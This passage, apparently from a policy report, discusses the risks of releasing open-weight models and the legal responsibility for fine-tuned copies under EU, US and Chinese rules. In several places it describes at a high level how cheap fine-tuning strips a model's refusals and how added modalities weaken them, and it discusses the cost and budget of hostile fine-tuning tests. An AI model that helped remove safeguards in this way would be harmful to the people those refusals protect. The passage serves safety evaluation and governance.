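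But none of them deals with accumulation. A developer can use marginal risk to judge whether withholding one model would prevent much harm, but needs a fixed limit to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. A careful report would therefore compare the model with the best open model available today, with a named older model that stays the same from one release to the next, and with a fixed risk ceiling. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend reviewing thresholds periodically in light of cumulative trends. If the model adds little risk over today's best open model but adds too much over the older one and exceeds the ceiling, the developer may still decide that withholding it is pointless because others have already released models above the ceiling. The developer should then say so, and not describe the model as low-risk.

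### Allowing for cheaper modification later

The weights remain available for as long as someone keeps a copy, so the cost of modifying them on release day is only a starting point. Suppose a dangerous modification costs $50,000 today. If the cost halves every h years, then after t years it will be

C(t) = $50,000 × 2^(−t/h)

The cost has to fall by a factor of 50 to reach $1,000, which takes about 5.64 halvings (log₂ 50). That would take about 5.6 years if the cost halves every year, or about 11.3 years if it halves every two years.

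| Years after release | Cost if it halves every year | Cost if it halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| 4 | $3,125 | $12,500 |
| 6 | $781 | $6,250 |
| 8 | $195 | $3,125 |
| 10 | $49 | $1,563 |
| 12 | $12 | $781 |

Neither rate is a forecast, because GPU rental prices have risen as well as fallen since 2023 and a new, smaller model can cut the cost within weeks. An error in today's estimate matters less than an error in the rate. If the modification costs $25,000, each date moves forward by one halving, which is one or two years depending on the rate.

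The cost of skilled labor may fall much faster than the cost of computing. Suppose $45,000 of the $50,000 pays for a specialist's time and $5,000 for GPUs. If a new coding agent can do nine-tenths of the specialist's work for a negligible fee, the total drops immediately to $9,500, with no change in GPU prices. At the yearly rate, the cost would then reach $1,000 about 2.4 years sooner. But after the drop, the GPU bill makes up more than half of the total, and it may fall slowly or not at all.

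It therefore helps to forecast each part of the cost separately. Zhang describes hostile groups by six attributes, including technical skill, subject knowledge, money and the time they are prepared to spend. An AI agent that can run a training job reduces the technical skill a group needs, but not the laboratory experience. The cost of a modification that depends on scarce data or physical testing could stay near $50,000 for many years.

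A developer can account for falling costs by giving the hostile fine-tuning test a larger budget. If costs halve every year, an attacker with $1,000 three years from now will be able to do what costs $8,000 today, so the test needs $8,000 to represent that attacker. To cover the whole period until the modification costs $1,000, the developer would have to spend the full $50,000 it costs today. Even then, the test would leave out methods nobody has invented yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements made after a release can raise a model's capabilities well beyond what the first safety tests showed.

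How far ahead a developer should look depends on how long its model will matter. If comparable open models would appear within 18 months anyway, the release makes the most difference during those 18 months. By the end of that period, the modification would still cost about $17,700 at the faster rate or $29,700 at the slower one. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it has the same weakness, because every other developer can make the same calculation. It is safer to assume the faster rate and publish only if the release would still be acceptable once the modification is cheap. If a developer is comfortable only because the modification costs $50,000, that barrier will probably disappear while the files are still in circulation.

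### A model that passes in text and fails in audio

Suppose the developer of the invented 12-billion-parameter model set two limits before testing. In the worst of five runs, the model may answer at most 12% of harmful requests as released, and at most 20% after harmless fine-tuning. The model meets both limits for text and images but exceeds both for audio, where its worst runs are 17% as released and 55% after fine-tuning.

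Averaging the three kinds of input would have hidden this, since the mean rates are about 9% and 18%. Each input has to pass by itself. The developer can then work through four steps:

1. If the hostile fine-tuning test shows that audio gives the model a dangerous capability above the fixed ceiling, don't publish weights that include it. Better refusals can't solve this, because a hostile group will remove them.
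2. If only the refusals fail, delay the release, repair them and repeat every test, including those for text and images. Fix a date for deciding what to do if the repair doesn't work.
3. If audio still fails on that date and the audio part can come out cleanly, publish the model without it. Test the reduced model first, and offer audio only as a hosted service with filters.
4. If the audio part can't come out, keep the whole model hosted until a repair passes.

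The invented model's problem is weak refusals in audio, so it starts at the second step. This fault mainly puts honest users at risk. A fraud ring gains little from it, because it can type its requests or strip the refusals. But a museum visitor who asks a dangerous question aloud may get an answer, particularly after the museum has trained the model on its archive. That visitor is still at risk even if other models have the same fault.

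Delaying the release is easy to defend, since a few weeks' wait does little harm compared with a permanent mistake. But the time has to be used for a repair or a test. Otherwise the delay only postpones the same decision, while people who can't read or type easily go without a tool they could have spoken to.

Repair has a fair chance of meeting the first limit, since even safety training without speech made MiniCPM-o 2.6 much safer on requests that included speech. The second limit is harder to meet because the repair has to survive other people's fine-tuning. The developer could publish its spoken safety examples with the model so that the museum can mix them into its training data. The developer should also check that the repaired model still answers harmless questions.

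A partial release gives people who need only text and images a model now and lets the developer decide about audio later. It suits models with a separate audio encoder and projector, which can be withheld. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder, so removing its small audio projection would leave much of the learned audio processing in place.

The main argument against partial release is that other people may add the missing part themselves. Someone could attach a public speech encoder and train a new projector. Lee and colleagues added vision to Llama-2 in a similar way, and doing so badly weakened the model's refusals. If many users want speech, the versions they make could be less safe than the one the developer held back. Partial release is the better choice when few people need audio, or when the hosted version is good and cheap enough that most of them won't build their own.

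If the developer publishes the audio part later, it should treat this as a new release. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. The new tests should include text, because repairing the audio may have changed the backbone that the model also uses to answer written requests.

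## Who is responsible for a modified model

If a museum fine-tunes Inkling on its archive and the modified model gives a visitor dangerous advice, the EU's rules for AI models place nearly all their duties on Thinking Machines, which trained the original, rather than on the museum. Other laws, such as those on liability, data protection or fraud, still apply to anyone who modifies or uses a model.

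### What the EU asks of the developer

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The duties depend on the licence and on whether the model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models.

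| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
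| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Licences don't qualify if they allow only research, or if they require a separate agreement for commercial use or above a certain number of users. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence meets these conditions, but Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably doesn't because its commercial terms are limited. A developer can verify users, forbid seriously dangerous uses, or sell optional services alongside the free weights without losing the exemption.

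The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. With 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, Inkling comes out just above that:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

The Commission accepts an error of 30% in such estimates, so this one alone can't show that Inkling exceeds the 10^25 threshold. But the official count also includes post-training and the generation of private synthetic data, which the formula leaves out. Inkling's total is therefore more likely than not above the threshold, and its open licence probably doesn't exempt it.

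A developer that crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. Thinking Machines could reasonably argue this for Inkling. It reports scores of 29.7% for Inkling and 53.3% for Claude Fable 5 on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The company couldn't cite Inkling's refusals, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. That rule is sensible for an open model, since anyone who modifies the model can remove its safeguards.

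Developers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and developers should take their release strategy into account. Evaluators should also draw out a model's capabilities as well as realistic misusers could. For an open release, this amounts to assuming that someone hostile will fine-tune the model, but the code doesn't specify that attacker's budget.

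The code also requires a developer to decide who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). If a developer applies this to modification, a named person has to answer for judging the weights safe to publish.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An order to withdraw an open model would stop new downloads from the developer but would not affect existing copies.

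### When a modifier takes on the developer's duties

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the European Commission uses a third of the computation that went into training the original. For Inkling, that is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Full fine-tuning on the museum's 3.5 million tokens takes far less:

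6 × 41 billion × 3.5 million ≈ 8.6 × 10^17 operations

This is about four million times below the threshold. The number of parameters cancels out because it appears in both calculations, so full fine-tuning reaches the threshold only by using a third as many tokens as the developer trained on, whatever the model's size. For Inkling, that is 15 trillion tokens. LoRA needs four operations per parameter instead of six, so it would take 22.5 trillion.

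Crossing Inkling's threshold would take about 3.5 million H100-hours and cost $13.5 million, at 30% utilisation and $3.92 an hour. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, and even that attacker would probably stay below the threshold.

Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took use a third of the legal thresholds instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Reaching the lower figure takes about $122,000 of H100 time. The museum's LoRA run on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 1/340,000 as much computation.

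The Commission first considered a much lower threshold. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* puts it at around 3 × 10^21 operations, or about $11,000 of H100 time. That could have covered some companies' projects, but the museum's run on Inkling would still have been about 3,500 times too small to reach it.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach its threshold today, and expects more to do so as modifiers use more computation. Cheap fine-tuning will stay below the threshold, because the changes that matter most for safety need so little computation. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because removing a model's refusals takes no more computation than teaching it regional accents. A threshold low enough to cover a fraud ring that removes refusals would also cover a museum that adds accents.

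The broader test of "significant change" could cover the fraud ring. A dollar's worth of fine-tuning that removes every refusal arguably changes a model's systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicator. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

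Someone whose modification did cross the threshold would have to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case they would also have to assess and reduce the modified model's risks. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping the model in-house wouldn't necessarily avoid these duties. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it sells.

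### The case for leaving small modifiers alone

If every fine-tuning run triggered a provider's duties, the museum would need a copyright policy and a published summary of its data for a job that costs $14 to $25. The fraud ring is already breaking the law and would ignore the rule. Regulators also could not supervise every run. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. Hugging Face alone hosts 3.27 million public models, or about 90,000 per staff member.

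Another argument is that responsibility should fall on whoever can foresee the risk. The Commission gives those who make large changes to a model their own risk duties because the original developer can't reasonably predict the effects. By the same reasoning, the developer can predict the effects of small changes and should have allowed for them before release. It can run one good set of fine-tuning tests on behalf of thousands of museums and clinics, most of which couldn't run them as well.

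This argument is convincing for deliberate misuse but weaker for accidents. In the audio experiments, the damage from harmless recordings varied enormously depending on which ones were used, and no developer can test everyone's data. A clinic may weaken a model in a way nobody anticipated, and the rules for general-purpose models don't require the clinic to check. A reasonable rule would require anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model to repeat the developer's public safety test and post both scores. This would cost a few dollars, and a regulator wouldn't need to read each result.

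### EU rules that depend on use

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, barely changed the rules above. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Elsewhere it added a ban that can apply to a modification of any size, because it depends on what a system produces.

The EU bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Anyone who adapts a model for this purpose and offers the result in the EU breaks the law, even if the training cost 50 cents. Anyone who uses a system to make such material also breaks the law.

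A developer with no such intention can also break it if the output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. How this applies to open models depends heavily on what "significant" means. The amended definitions don't settle whether the word covers training an adapter, which takes some skill, or loading one that a stranger has published, which takes a few clicks. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the same law, lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards. It also states that corrections after reported misuse should be reasonable for the way the developer released the system, including as open source.

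Open-source developers had reason to want that qualification. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. It is less clear who will find the offenders, a doubt Soares (2026) raised in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* when Parliament voted in June.

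The clinic may face a different rule. Someone who turns an AI system into a "high-risk" one, which can include a tool for diagnosing patients, becomes the provider of that system no matter how little they trained it. Under the European Union's amendments, the original provider must then hand over documentation, describe known failures and give the new provider access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should make the system high-risk. According to Gao, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

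### The United States and China

US policy focuses on the original release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the government also imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, which briefly took Fable 5 offline worldwide (Huxiu, *欧盟的“有条件需要*, 2026). The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

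The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government tests only the developer's version of a model or also a fine-tuned copy. For an open model, testing a fine-tuned copy would be more useful.

California's SB 53 goes further by counting retraining towards its compute threshold, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), although its main disclosure duties begin at deployment. The threshold is 10^26 operations, about nine times Inkling's estimated total. The museum's fine-tuning would add less than a ten-millionth to that total, so counting cheap modifications like this one doesn't bring the model near the threshold either.

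China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI put the duties on whoever offers a service to the public in China, regardless of compute or training cost. These duties include responsibility for the content the service generates. A museum that opened its modified model to visitors in China would have them, but one that used the model only for internal cataloguing would not. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and not law, warns that flaws in a foundation model can pass to models that others fine-tune from it. Fine-tuning can also damage a sound model.

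Huxiu also says China might restrict the export of its most advanced weights. People outside China who modify models might then have fewer new Chinese models to start from.

### What fine-tuning services and hosting sites can stop

Private companies see far more modifications than any regulator does. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's service, it is unsettled whether the customer or the company counts as the modifier. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that the answer may depend on who controls the weights. If so, a company that doesn't let customers download their modified models would bear more responsibility than one that does.

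Checking customers' training data isn't enough for a fine-tuning service to prevent harm. OpenAI has screened this data since it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in 2023, yet researchers used the service that year to remove most of the model's refusals. Screening would also let through harmless recordings like the museum's.

Testing the finished adapter would catch more and cost little. If a service ran the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and allowed 300 tokens for each answer, it would generate 156,000 tokens. At Inkling's listed price of $4.68 per million tokens, that costs about 73 cents, plus the cost of a model to judge the answers. Showing the customer the scores from before and after training would help the clinic that never thought to test, but a hostile customer would rent a GPU elsewhere.

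Hosting sites have even less formal responsibility for what people upload. The Commission's guidelines treat the person who develops and uploads a model as the provider, not the site that stores it. Sites mostly act on their own rules and on general EU law, which requires them to handle reports of illegal content. Hugging Face's policy forbids malicious software and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Thousands of models that don't refuse requests remain on the site, so it evidently doesn't treat a lack of refusals alone as a violation.

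In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, an open text model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an extremist-friendly message board. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Sites can act quickly when the harm is obvious, as Hugging Face did with the AI agent's 13 malicious repositories, or when a business partner insists. But they can't recover copies that people have already made, such as those in the surviving archive of sexual deepfake models.

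Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence permits any modification, so Thinking Machines couldn't demand that a site take down a copy merely because someone had removed the model's refusals. A licence with safety conditions would give a developer grounds to demand removal, but it wouldn't help against someone who shares the files privately.

### What to retest before using a fine-tuned model

AI law, then, does not require most honest modifiers to test their models for safety, although testing is good practice. Thinking Machines advises anyone who deploys Inkling to evaluate it for their own use, language and population, especially where vulnerable people are involved. It also recommends filters and monitoring, and warns against medical or legal use without further fine-tuning, specialist testing and human oversight.

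The museum or clinic should run each test below both before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in every kind of input the application accepts, and in combination | Refusals that survived in text but not in speech or images |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | A model that has become too cautious to be useful |
| Questions where a wrong answer could injure someone | Confident bad advice, which a refusal test doesn't measure |
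| Recordings or pictures kept out of training | Memorised examples |
| The finished application, with and without its filters and instructions | How much protection disappears if someone copies only the weights |

A small test can miss a high failure rate. If the clinic asks 30 different questions about overdoses, a model that gives dangerous answers to 10% of such questions would still pass without a failure about 4% of the time. With 300 questions and no failures, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because it would mean 50 dangerous answers to 5,000 real questions. The clinic might therefore send every question about overdoses to staff, however well the model scores.

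The organisation should repeat the tests whenever it changes the training data, loads another adapter, compresses the model or starts accepting a new kind of input. When it introduces a new system prompt or filter, it should repeat at least the last test in the table.

If the museum shares its model, it should publish the scores from before and after training, describe the data, and include the safety instruction it uses. Otherwise the next museum may assume that the developer's published safety scores still apply.
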